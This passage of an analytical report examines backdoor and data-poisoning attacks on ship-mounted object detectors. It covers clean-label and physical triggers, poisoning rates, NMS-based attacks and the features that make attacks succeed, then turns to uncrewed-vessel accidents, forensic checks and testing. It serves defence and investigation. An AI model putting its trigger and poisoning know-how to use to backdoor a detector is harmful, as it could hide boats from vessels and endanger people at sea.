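The experiment matters most for how developers check their data. Labelling images in-house, as Bauza's developers did, helps against an attacker who falsifies labels. But in a clean-label attack, developers can label every image correctly themselves and still train a compromised model.

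This result is weaker evidence of collision risk than the Plymouth one, though, because the model still drew a box in all 168 frames and only mislabeled the object. Lee and Lee's scenario requires a ship that ignores ferries but raises an alarm for small boats, so it is mainly a security problem.

### A later study with inconsistent figures

Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, come closest to a follow-up. They also used YOLOv5 and a clean-label attack, on an improved version of the Singapore Maritime Dataset. They report that poisoning made the model mistake rafts for boats. Accuracy on rafts fell from 88.6% to 64.3%, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed.

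The paper's details are inconsistent. The share of rafts misclassified as boats is 36.1% in the text but 20.7% in the table of errors. The same table shows that 35.7% of rafts were misclassified as any other class, which is close to the figure in the text, so the text may mistakenly report all raft errors. The paper's list of dataset classes does not include rafts. Elsewhere, the poisoned model misclassifies boats as "plaques" and an unnamed object as a "swarm".

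Most of the paper's measurements concern evasion rather than poisoning, and two of the evasion tables are inconsistent. For the same standard method at the same strength, accuracy is 61.2% in one table and 52.6% in the other. Ingle and colleagues also count it as a merit that accuracy falls more gently under their method than under its rivals, but this means their attack does less damage. At the highest strength, their method leaves the detector with 61.4% accuracy, while the crudest rival leaves it with 13.2%. Their attack is, however, harder for a person to notice.

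Their scores for ordinary detection raise a further difficulty. This is the mAP for each class in the two studies:

| Class | Lee and Lee | Ingle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Vessel/ship | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| Ferry | 0.855 | 0.840 |
| Kayak | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Buoy | 0.895 | 0.889 |
| Sailboat | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Others | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| All | 0.858 | 0.857 |

No pair of scores differs by more than 0.015. Using the same footage and the same family of detector would make the scores more alike, but the two studies report different numbers of objects in every class, and scores for rare classes such as kayaks usually vary more than this between training runs. Whatever the reason, the table cannot count as independent confirmation.

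The study also does not reproduce the earlier effect. Its error table shows that the model misclassifies only 1.7% of boats as ferries. This does not support Lee and Lee's finding, but it does not contradict it either, since an attack aimed at one scene would hardly show up in an average over all boats. The paper is best left out of any estimate of how well poisoning works at sea.

### What researchers have done since 2023

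No published study appears to have repeated the Plymouth trial. The version that Walter and colleagues published in *Applied Artificial Intelligence* in September 2024 describes the same work. Both 2023 experiments therefore remain unreplicated. They used YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, which were standard choices at the time. A vessel built in 2026 may well use a newer detector, and nobody has reported whether a physical trigger works on one at sea. Cost is probably one reason for the lack of tests, and danger another, because a full test means sending one boat towards another and expecting it not to stop.

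Research on attacks against maritime cameras has continued, but mainly on unpoisoned models. Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO models*, studied whether evasion attacks made for one maritime detector also work on others. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested adversarial patches only digitally, on images of hulls from a shore camera's viewpoint. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) describes a defensive method from Plymouth that combines several sensors.

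The emphasis on evasion is understandable. Walter and colleagues rated the backdoor among the most effective attacks they tried, but they considered a physical adversarial patch one of the most likely because it requires no access to the training data. Reifschneider's summary of earlier attacks on onboard maritime autonomy also covers patches and altered images.

Backdoor research is further along in neighbouring fields. *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor for detectors that work on aerial images, such as those taken by drones. These images show targets from above, so the result provides little evidence about a camera near the waterline, where a distant boat is a few pixels on the horizon.

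A Dutch study of land vehicles is more relevant because it includes a caution about the attack's practicality that the Plymouth paper lacks. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built a set of images of military and civilian vehicles at the research organisation TNO and poisoned detectors with a modified version of the BadDet attack. The backdoor worked only after they had tampered with a substantial portion of the data, and they question whether an attacker could do this in practice. Their dataset was small and had limited variety, so the share needed might differ for a larger one.

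Walter and colleagues also followed BadDet, and their direct access to the training data let them tamper with as much of it as they liked. If their flag needed a similarly large share of poisoned images, the trial represents an attack by an insider or an intruder in the developer's systems much better than one by a stranger who adds a few images to a public dataset.

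## Backdoor experiments on object detectors outside shipping

The maritime trials do not establish how often a trigger works or how much training data an attacker has to tamper with. Researchers have measured both for detectors trained on people, traffic signs and everyday objects. These figures are far more complete than any maritime data, but the two most thorough filmed tests covered distances of no more than 17 metres from the camera.

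### From pasted patches to ordinary objects

Most of this research dates from 2022 onwards. *BadDet* attacked two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, on the public image sets COCO and PASCAL VOC, using small patterns pasted digitally into the images as triggers. In one of its four attacks, a single patch in the corner of an image changed the label the detector gave to every object in it. In the same year, Luo and colleagues made detectors miss any object with a white patch covering 1% of its bounding box. They also printed the patch and stuck it on scissors and a phone, but published only example photographs of that test.

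Unlike a pasted patch, a real one changes in appearance with light and viewing angle. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used cars and drones to film real triggers on traffic signs and vehicles. Models trained on pasted triggers responded poorly to the real ones, according to Dunnett and colleagues. *Detector Collapse* (2024) also reports that triggers with a fixed style were ineffective in real scenes.

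Later work therefore used ordinary things as triggers. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) used a T-shirt, *CIS-BA* used a person standing under an umbrella, and *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used a mug. In *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is one ordinary object overlapping another in the picture.

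| Study | Detectors and images | Share poisoned | Success | Clean score | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadDet*, relabelling, as retested by Dunnett and colleagues | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO; COCO | Default rate of the original work | 99%, but the true label often remained | 2–4 points lower | Digital |
| Luo and colleagues, hiding | Faster R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN, TOOD; COCO | 5% | Average precision 14–22 on triggered images, against 53–55 for clean models | 0.5–1 point lower | Digital, with a few physical examples |
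| Ma and colleagues, hiding | YOLOv3, YOLOv4, CenterNet; VOC and own photographs | 3% | 98–99% | No meaningful loss | Physical |
| Ma and colleagues, hiding | Faster R-CNN; same images | 3% | 14%, or 94% with control of training | No meaningful loss | Physical |
| *CIS-BA*, hiding or relabelling | YOLOv3, YOLOv8; COCO | 1.5% | About 99% | At most 0.9 points lower | Physical |
| Dunnett and colleagues, hiding | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO, YOLOv5; traffic signs | 50%, with control of training | 93–98% digital, 60–85% physical | 1–6 points lower | Both |
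| *Phantom*, hiding | YOLOv8, v9, v11, v12; COCO and VOC | Up to 9%, with control of training | 82–88% on COCO, 95–97% on VOC | At most 0.5 points lower | Digital tests, with physical examples |

"Control of training" means that the attacker also influences how the model learns, as a hired training service could. The success rates are not strictly comparable, because some count video frames and others count objects in still images. Ma and colleagues give a poisoning rate of up to 20% for *BadDet*'s hiding attack, which is not in the table.

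### Hiding a person with a T-shirt

Ma and colleagues tried to make detectors fail to detect anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, an effect they call cloaking. The shirt cost about $3.50. They poisoned the training set with 502 photographs, about 3% of the set, plus 50 taken in poor light or at longer range. They then filmed people indoors, in a corridor, outdoors and at a car park entrance, in clips of 6 to 22 seconds.

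Without the 50 extra photographs, average success on YOLOv3 was 86% instead of 98%, and in one clip that extended to 10 metres it was 58% instead of 100%. So the backdoor worked best in conditions that the poisoned photographs had covered. An attacker at sea would presumably need photographs of the trigger taken from hundreds of metres away, in several kinds of light.

The trigger was also fairly specific. When the wearer walked away and the bear was out of sight, the detector missed the person in only 5 of 661 frames. When people wore three blue shirts with other pictures, it missed them in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. An object that happens to resemble the trigger can therefore set off a backdoor when no attacker is present.

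Faster R-CNN resisted this attack because it works in two stages, first proposing regions that might hold an object and then classifying them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do both at once. Ma and colleagues explain that the poisoned examples teach the first stage to treat the shirt's wearer as background, but training uses only a random sample of background regions and often leaves the wearer out. The attack's success rate was above 80% in two car park clips and below 12% in all the others. When the team also altered the training process, the average success rate rose to 94%.

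A two-stage detector therefore gives some protection against a bad data supplier but little against a bad model supplier. Bauza, the Plymouth vessel, ran YOLOv8, a one-stage detector, so it lacked even the protection against a bad data supplier.

The team also retrained a backdoored CenterNet on clean images, as a developer might, to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 78.5%.

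After retraining, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% in the four clips filmed within 2 metres but fell to an average of 67% in the three filmed out to 10 metres. Retraining may therefore weaken a backdoor first at long range, where an attack at sea would need it to work. The clips differed in other ways, though, and one that reached 8 metres stayed at 95%. Fine-tuning a general-purpose detector on maritime images would also change the detector's surroundings and classes much more than adding elephants did, and could weaken the backdoor further.

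### How far tampered data alone can go

Dunnett and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from these results, which make data poisoning look easy, at least against one-stage detectors. They rebuilt the attack of Luo and colleagues and counted how many objects disappeared. Luo and colleagues had instead measured average precision, which also drops when a model draws extra boxes around an object it still detects. On COCO, the attack hid 98% of objects from DINO, a transformer-based detector, but only 44% from Faster R-CNN and 29% from FCOS. On photographs of real traffic signs, it hid between 0.5% and 38%, depending on the detector. Poisoning a larger share of the data made the attack only modestly more effective and badly damaged ordinary performance.

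The two teams used very different triggers, which probably explains most of the disagreement. The T-shirt covered much of the person and appeared in real photographs during training. The retest used a blue square, pasted in digitally, that was about a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side. A flag or hull cover is closer in size to the T-shirt, but an attacker may not be able to get realistic photographs of one into a maritime dataset.

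The share of data that an attacker must poison also varies. Another clothing-based attack, in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), succeeded 58% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, 78% with 2%, 85% with 5% and 90% with 50%. For the person under an umbrella, *CIS-BA* reports that success levelled off once more than about 0.9% of the data was poisoned. The attack in the Dutch vehicle study, by contrast, needed a substantial portion of a small dataset, so a developer can't treat any particular percentage as safe.

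Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, BadDet+, interferes with training directly. It worked on all four detectors, but its success rate at hiding signs was 13 to 34 percentage points lower with real triggers than with digital ones. DINO's score on clean images dropped by 6 points, but a buyer would need an untampered copy to notice.

### Phantom: one object hides another

*Phantom* is more relevant to collisions than its traffic scenes suggest, because one object triggers the backdoor and the detector gets a different object wrong. Most other triggers are placed on the same object that the detector gets wrong.

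The attack exploits non-maximum suppression (NMS), a step that removes duplicate detections. A detector usually proposes several boxes for each object. NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it too much, with overlap measured the same way as when grading detectors.

Huo and colleagues trained detectors so that a certain kind of object overlapping the victim changes the order of these confidence scores. The clean-up step then removes the victim's correct box. Depending on the variant, the detector reports nothing in its place, a wrong class, a misplaced box or an additional object. In one example, a person in front of a sheep triggers the backdoor, and the detector reports the sheep as a dog. The images need no painted or pasted pattern.

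The supplement to *Phantom* gives success rates of 78.5–89.2% on COCO and 90.7–98.0% on VOC across the four variants and four YOLO versions. Every COCO rate equals a whole number divided by 65, which suggests that each test had 65 cases. For 54 successes out of 65, or 83.1%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 90%. The differences between YOLO versions may therefore be due to chance, but the attack clearly worked most of the time.

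The supplement also contains a possible warning sign for defenders. Overall clean scores barely changed, but the COCO score for the victim's class fell by 10.5 to 12 points in the variant that misplaces boxes and by 15 to 19 in the one that invents objects. The hiding variant left that score almost unchanged, so these figures appear to come from ordinary test images, not triggered ones. COCO has 80 classes, so a 19-point loss in one changes the average by only about a quarter of a point. In a detector with seven classes, like the one Lee and Lee trained, it would change the average by nearly 3 points. A developer who checks each class separately has a better chance of noticing the loss, unless the attacker chose the hiding variant.

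Huo and colleagues also filmed real cars and pedestrians outdoors. When a car overlapped a pedestrian in the picture, the detector labelled the pedestrian a pizza, assigned a random class or drew no box. They describe the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, but the supplement gives no success rate or range for these scenes.

*Phantom* reports that its attack is highly sensitive to the size and position of the triggering object and does not work on detectors without NMS, such as DETR. Choosing such a detector would stop this attack but not backdoors in general, since *DETOUR* uses the mug to attack DETR. Preliminary tests in *DETOUR* show that simpler triggers depend heavily on position and size. A patch that the model had learned in one corner of the image succeeded only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions. Success reached 87% at the right position and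 size, but fell when the patch was enlarged or shrunk. Training with views of the mug at many sizes, positions and angles reduced this weakness.

*CIS-BA* also depends on how two objects are arranged, and its video evidence is better. The attack's success rate stayed above 96% in a video where the person's distance ranged from 1 to 17 metres. The backdoor sometimes activated by accident when the umbrella was almost in the right position, usually at a rate below 2%, but at 11% in one video. It was absent from the finest grid of YOLOv3's internal outputs, probably because each cell covers too little of the picture to include both objects. Detectors of this type rely on the finest grid for small objects, such as distant boats.

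Some vessels use semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as a class such as water or obstacle instead of drawing boxes around objects. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes an attack in which a small natural trigger in one part of the image changes how the model labels pixels elsewhere. *ConSeg* (2025) mentions a version designed for triggers far from the pixels they affect. Both attacks are more like a buoy hiding a boat some distance to its side than *Phantom* is, but they apply to segmentation models rather than object detectors.

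### Other sensors and reused components

A thermal camera records heat, so a coloured flag at the same temperature as its surroundings would hardly show up, and the attacker needs a warm or cold pattern. Ma and colleagues cite a first backdoor attack on thermal detectors with a poisoning rate of around 20%, much higher than in their own attack. Adding a thermal camera could help if its model were trained on different data and came from a different supplier, since the attacker would then have to poison both models and show both triggers.

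Lidar detectors can also be backdoored, but the trigger has to reflect laser light in the right way. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026) point out that digitally designed triggers often fail in practice because their designs don't account for how different materials reflect light. They developed an attack, MOBA, to account for these differences. None of these lidar results comes from tests on the water, where spray and wet surfaces would presumably alter reflections further.

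A detector can also inherit a backdoor from its encoder, the part that turns an image into numerical features before another part looks for objects. Developers often reuse an encoder trained by someone else. If a trigger changes the encoder's features, several otherwise different detectors built on it could share the same weakness. The CenterNet retraining comes closest to measuring this, but it reused most of a complete detector, which favours the attacker more than reusing only the encoder and adding an entirely new detector.

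Open-vocabulary detectors search for objects that a user describes in words, such as "small boat with an outboard motor". An operator could add a new kind of craft without retraining the detector, and could search for the same boat using several descriptions. It is unclear whether a backdoor would survive a change of wording, and the physical experiments described above do not test this because they all used detectors with fixed classes.

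### What carries over to the sea

Distance is the biggest obstacle to applying these results. A person 1.7 metres tall at 17 metres, the longest range in *CIS-BA*, looks as tall as a 2-metre-high boat at 20 metres. An 8-metre boat seen from the side would span the same angle at roughly 80 metres, but the USV in the earlier head-on example had to start turning at 400 metres.

Dunnett and colleagues also skipped any object whose trigger would have been under 4 pixels wide, which in effect excluded objects less than 40 pixels across on their shorter side. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a boat 2 metres high falls below 40 pixels in height beyond 50 metres. For the boat to measure 40 pixels at 400 metres, the lens would need eight times the focal length.

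Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the attack works less well on small objects. On triggered images, the backdoored detectors' average precision was 57–61% below that of clean detectors for small objects and 77–84% below for medium-sized ones. This comparison is only rough, because average precision has the weakness that Dunnett and colleagues identified. In COCO, "small" means an area below 32 by 32 pixels, and an 8-metre boat 2 metres high falls in that category beyond about 125 metres.

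Small size may also help an attacker, because detectors often give distant boats confidence scores barely above the reporting threshold, and even a weak trigger could push them below it. The experiments did not test this separately. On balance, the evidence suggests that the defender has the advantage at long range, except against very large triggers such as a big flag or a painted hull.

Relative motion makes a *Phantom*-type attack harder still. A boat on a collision course stays on the same bearing, while most fixed objects drift across the view. Take the earlier crossing example, with the USV heading north at 8 metres per second and the motorboat 1,000 metres away. Suppose a 4-metre dinghy is moored on the same bearing at 400 metres. Its bearing changes by

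$$\frac{8 \times 0.6}{400} = 0.012 \text{ radians per second}$$

The dinghy is about 0.010 radians wide in the camera's view, and an 8-metre motorboat about 0.008. Their bounding boxes can therefore touch for at most about 1.5 seconds, and overlap heavily for less. The USV would still have most of the approach to detect the motorboat.

The effect lasts only if the triggering object keeps pace with the victim, as a dinghy towed close behind a yacht does. The objects' relative size also matters. If a motorboat's box measures 20 by 10 pixels and lies entirely inside a ship's box of 200 by 50, their overlap is only 2% by the NMS measure, so a motorboat passing in front of a ship would probably not trigger this kind of backdoor.

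A backdoor attack can keep working through a long encounter. In one *CIS-BA* video with more than a minute of triggered footage, the attack succeeded in about 97–99% of the triggered frames, but the distance stayed at 5.5 metres. In a real approach, the trigger appears steadily larger and the light may change.

Glare could help or hinder a backdoor trigger. Ma and colleagues found that distance and lighting mattered most, and bright outdoor scenes often gave better results than dim indoor ones. But sunlight on a basketball court is different from sunlight reflected off water straight into the lens. *CIS-BA* worked without trouble in a backlit corridor because its trigger depends more on shapes and positions than on colours. The Plymouth flag worked better with the sun behind the camera, as expected for a coloured trigger.

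Apart from the Plymouth team's observations, the effects of a rolling deck and spray remain largely untested. Most of the cloaking and umbrella videos used a fixed camera with people moving in front of it. Blur would probably degrade a detailed pattern like the bear sooner than a large block of colour. Rolling tilts the whole image, so the arrangement of two objects stays the same, but the overlap between their upright bounding boxes changes.

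Having few classes also limits the choice of trigger for *Phantom*, because the trigger has to be something the detector recognises. A maritime model may recognise little besides boats and buoys, which overlap constantly in a marina. Ordinary harbour tests could therefore reveal a backdoor that responds to such overlaps, or the backdoor could cause a missed detection on a busy day when nobody is attacking. On open water, such overlaps might not occur for months, so a developer who tested only there could easily fail to find the backdoor.

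## What accident investigations of uncrewed vessels show

Several small uncrewed vessels have collided with other craft since 2024. No investigator has attributed any of the collisions to data poisoning, but they show what happens when an uncrewed vessel does not react to a boat in its path, and how little the people in charge of it may be able to do.

### Lake Erie, August 2024

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a research USV about six miles off Monroe, Michigan. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using the USV, a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48, to collect water samples. The impact threw the motorboat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and the USV jammed in one of the motorboat's propellers. NOAA lost a vessel worth about $186,000, and the motorboat sustained about $100,000 in damage.

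The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in October 2026 as report MIR2632. Schuler's *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (2026) reports that the USV was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. The USV could not assess or avoid traffic, so the look-out depended on a pilot ashore, whose monitoring the NTSB judged passive and insufficient. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) adds that the pilot was working from home and that the USV's navigation cameras and video recording were off.

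In this collision, the USV behaved much as it would have if a backdoor had hidden every boat from it. A backdoored camera model could not have been the cause, because the cameras were off.

The motorboat's operator, who had six decades of boating experience, never saw the USV either. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves, an hour before sunset. It had no sound signal, and its fibreglass hull would probably have returned little radar energy. AIS would have revealed the USV, but the motorboat was using neither AIS nor radar, and the rules required neither.

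This weakens one of the safeguards in the earlier list of conditions for a collision, the chance that the other boat will get out of the way, because a helmsman can't avoid a USV he can't see. Another USV might have done no better than the helmsman. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, a foot of hull is 1 pixel high at 300 metres, and a boat at 20 knots covers that distance in 29 seconds.

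The pilot ashore was better placed to spot the other vessel, because a 45-foot motorboat is much easier to see than a surfboard-shaped USV. If the cameras had been on and the pilot had spotted the boat at 1,000 metres, there would have been 97 seconds to react. Even if taking control took 20 seconds, the USV could still have moved more than 70 metres at 2 knots, many times the width of the motorboat. An attentive pilot with a working camera could probably have prevented the collision.

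Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*, lists the NTSB's six recommendations:

- The Coast Guard, whose draft policies on uncrewed vessels date back to 2020, should set national safety standards covering visibility and collision avoidance.
- It should write those standards into federal regulations.
- NOAA should make sure that other boaters can see its uncrewed vessels.
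- NOAA should test whether they can.
- NOAA should match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.
- SeaTrac should make the SP-48 easier to see, as far as is practicable.

The fifth is the most relevant to a backdoor. An operator who believes a vessel can avoid traffic by itself will presumably watch it less closely, and a backdoored vessel has less autonomy than its operator thinks.

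### X18 and *Iceni Legend*, September 2025

The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has finished investigating a collision on 19 September 2025 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, but has not yet published the causes. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), the 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* was heading for a wind turbine with six people aboard when, at 12:13, it collided with X18, a 4.58-metre USV carrying out an underwater survey. Nobody was hurt. *Iceni Legend* took in water through its damaged port bow but returned to port without help. X18 sank, and its wreckage is still on the seabed.

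The sky was clear, with a half-metre swell and a 10-knot wind. MAIB describes the sun as low, but it was nearly 40 degrees above the horizon at the time, so direct glare is a less obvious explanation than MAIB's description implies.

MAIB examined the conditions on the day, how well the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the regulations for uncrewed vessels. The interim report does not describe X18's sensors or state whether software or a person was steering it. Until the full report appears, the accident shows little more than that a USV and a crewed vessel can collide in clear weather at midday.

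### The US Navy tests, summer 2025

An accident off California looks more like what a backdoor might cause. David Jeans reported for Reuters in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a Navy test the month before. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, a second autonomous boat hit the stalled boat on the starboard side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and apparently continuing on its course afterwards. From the video, the second boat appears to have been a GARC, a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies, and the stalled boat appears to have been a Corsair, built by Saronic.

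A detector that failed to report the stalled boat would explain why a fast autonomous boat hit it in daylight, but so would several other faults. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that this accident and an earlier one came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. If detections never reach the software that steers, the boat holds its course even though the detector is working correctly. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, and no public account establishes whether the moving boat was using a camera model.

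In the earlier accident, on 23 June, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* blamed an "inadvertent command" that started the engine, but did not answer a question about whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

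Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). According to Manson, an operator on the dock mistakenly disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to its towboat. The drone boat sped away, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, then turned back towards it. Another captain steered between the drone boat and the man in the water. If Manson is right, the software had probably detected the towboat correctly, and the danger came from applying a sensible distance rule while the two boats were tied together.

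### Severity, look-out and human intervention

Nobody died in these four accidents, but all the uncrewed vessels were small boats, and X18 weighed only 840 kilograms. On Lake Erie, most of the energy came from the crewed boat. A faster USV would contribute much more, since a boat has 56 times as much kinetic energy at 30 knots as at 4. The California collision caused no reported injuries because no one was on the stalled boat's deck. These accidents give no basis for estimating what a large uncrewed ship would do to a fishing boat.

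Poor look-out is a problem on crewed vessels too. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* concerns a crewed cutter. Among other measures, the board urged owners of small craft to fit a radar reflector or an AIS transponder. Either would also help against a backdoor, because a USV could then detect a small boat without relying on its camera.

Human intervention failed for a different reason in each accident. The Lake Erie pilot was not watching closely enough to know that intervention was needed. In July 2025 the officials were busy with one faulty boat when the other hit it. In June the towboat's captain knew what was wrong but, in Manson's account, had no means of taking control. About three minutes passed before a third boat pulled him from the water. The head-on encounter worked through earlier lasts 78 seconds from first detection to impact.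 An operator would need to be watching, recognise the problem and have working controls in less time than the June rescue took.

### Why the accidents give no frequency for poisoning

Only two of the four accidents can be ruled out as backdoor cases with any confidence. The cameras were off in the Lake Erie accident, and the June capsizing had another explanation. The other two cannot be ruled out because the causes of the X18 collision are unpublished and the explanation of the July collision comes from one anonymous source.

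Two cleared accidents prove almost nothing about how common poisoning is. By the same exact method used earlier for Lee and Lee's video clips, finding no cases among *n* independent accidents gives an upper limit for the true share of

$$p_{\text{high}} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For *n* = 2, the upper bound is 84%. Ruling out a backdoor in all four accidents would lower it only to 60%. The true share is surely far smaller because the attack is difficult, but the accident record is too short to show this. Estimating a rate per voyage would also require the number of hours that vessels with camera models have spent at sea. The four accidents are not a random sample, because they are ones that happened to attract attention.

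No public source appears to document a confirmed backdoor in the perception system of a vessel in service. The nearest cases are deliberate tests on real vessels, such as the Plymouth flag trial and the attacks in *Adversarial AI testcases for maritime autonomous systems*. For AI more broadly, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes relatively few documented incidents in operation, despite an extensive academic literature on the security of AI and AI agents. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, states that scans of models in public repositories have not found coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems.

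That is mildly reassuring for developers who start from popular public models. It is less relevant to a detector that a company has fine-tuned privately and never uploaded, and a scan can miss some kinds of backdoor. The four accidents here are also a reason for caution, because none of the published accounts mentions anyone examining a detector for tampering.

### Could an investigator recognise a backdoor?

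An investigator who tested the detector after a collision would probably find that it worked. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) notes this difficulty for deployed systems in general. But images recorded during the accident may show the trigger, so the investigator can search what was in view instead of every possible pattern. Someone testing a model before it goes to sea doesn't have this advantage.

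Using that advantage would take several kinds of record:

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw images, exactly as the detector received them | Whether the other boat was visible, and what else in view might have been a trigger |
| Detector outputs, including boxes below the confidence threshold | Whether the detector missed, mislabelled or misplaced the boat, or later software discarded a correct box |
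| The model file, with its version and settings | Whether the same images produce the same error again |
| Training images and labels, with a history of who supplied or changed them | Whether the model could have learned the error from tampered examples, and where those came from |
| Tracker, radar, AIS and steering logs | Why nothing else on the vessel made up for the error |

The natural first step is to run the recorded images through the recorded model. If the detector misses the boat again, the fault is in the model or its settings. If it finds the boat, the investigator should look at the camera link, the tracker or the planner. This test works only with the exact model file that was on the vessel, so the log should include the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

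If the other boat was flying an unusual flag, the next step is to remove the flag from the picture and see whether the detector finds the boat, then add the flag to pictures of other boats. Suppose the detector finds all 50 boats in a test set when the pictures are unedited, but misses 45 with the flag added and 2 with a plain cloth of the same size added instead. The flag is then responsible, because glare, haze or distance would not produce that pattern.

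An error that occurs with the flag in view still wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model, because an adversarial patch can make an untampered detector miss boats. Retraining the detector from the archived data would help to distinguish tampering from a patch. If the retrained detector makes the same error with the flag, the training data is the likely source, and the investigator can look for images that contain the flag. If it doesn't, someone may have altered the original model's weights or training process, though a patch designed for the original might also fail on the retrained detector.

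Finding the images that caused a backdoor would not establish whether someone planted it deliberately. A flag might appear next to missing labels because a contractor was careless. NIST warns in its taxonomy that a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data, so the case for sabotage would rest mostly on who added the images, when, and what else that person had changed. MAIB conducts safety investigations to prevent accidents, not to determine liability, so it could report a backdoor as a cause and leave the search for the culprit to the police.

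A targeted attack such as Lee and Lee's would be harder to recognise. It has no portable trigger, so adding or removing objects in the image might not change the network's output, and its poisoned training images are correctly labelled. The investigator would have to find the few training images that the network represents similarly to the accident scene.

The accidents above suggest that the records may often be missing. On Lake Erie the video recording was off. Anything X18 stored only on board sank with it. The public video of the July collision shows the boats from outside, so it doesn't show what either boat's software had detected. After the Lake Erie collision, the Coast Guard requested details of the USV's operations, characteristics, lighting and collision avoidance system (NOAA, 2024). Such a request would not necessarily produce a model file, let alone its training data.

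Storage is a constraint only for the images. One uncompressed colour camera at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and five frames a second produces about 112 gigabytes an hour, too much to send over most satellite links. A vessel could keep the last ten minutes, about 19 gigabytes, in a recorder built to survive sinking. Ordinary video compression saves space but can blur away a trigger only a few pixels wide. Detector outputs of twenty boxes per frame, with six numbers per box, come to less than 10 megabytes an hour, so a vessel could send them ashore continuously and they would survive if it sank.

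Voyage data recorders are an established way to solve part of this problem. The NTSB recommended them for the Coast Guard's cutters after the collision with the small boat, because electronic data and bridge audio would have given investigators more information. The MASS Code also has a provision on data logging. But a recorder on the vessel can't preserve the training data, which the developer or its suppliers hold ashore and would have to keep for a long time. The NTSB published its Lake Erie findings more than 26 months after the collision. By then, a developer that retrains its detector every few months could have replaced the model and discarded its training data several times.

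## Testing in simulation, at sea and by red teams

Suppose a USV goes through 10,000 independent test encounters without a collision. If its true collision rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/10000} \approx 0.0003$$

The test team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, but only for encounters like those it tested. If none of them contained the trigger, the vessel could still fail in every encounter where an attacker supplies it.

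A trigger that occurs naturally on the water might turn up in a test by luck, but knowing the trigger helps far more than running more tests. If one encounter in 100,000 includes the trigger, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of including it. A tester who knew the trigger could put it in every test. If it works 90% of the time, two tests would have a 99% chance of exposing the backdoor.

### How a simulated collision test works

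Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of encounters. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues work at DNV, a Norwegian classification society that checks ships against technical standards. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe an automated test loop:

1. A scenario manager sets the positions, courses and speeds of the other vessels, along with the weather and the configuration of the vessel under test.
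2. The simulator plays out the encounter with the navigation system in control.
3. An evaluation module scores the result against COLREG and other requirements.
4. A search method uses the scores to choose new encounters where the system is likely to do badly, and the loop repeats.

A human tester sets up the process, spot-checks the results and looks into odd ones. Scoring is hard because COLREG's drafters deliberately left terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" flexible.

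Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, deal with this by writing the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A simple requirement is that the distance *d* to another vessel always stays above a safe minimum. Its score, called robustness, is the smallest margin during the encounter:

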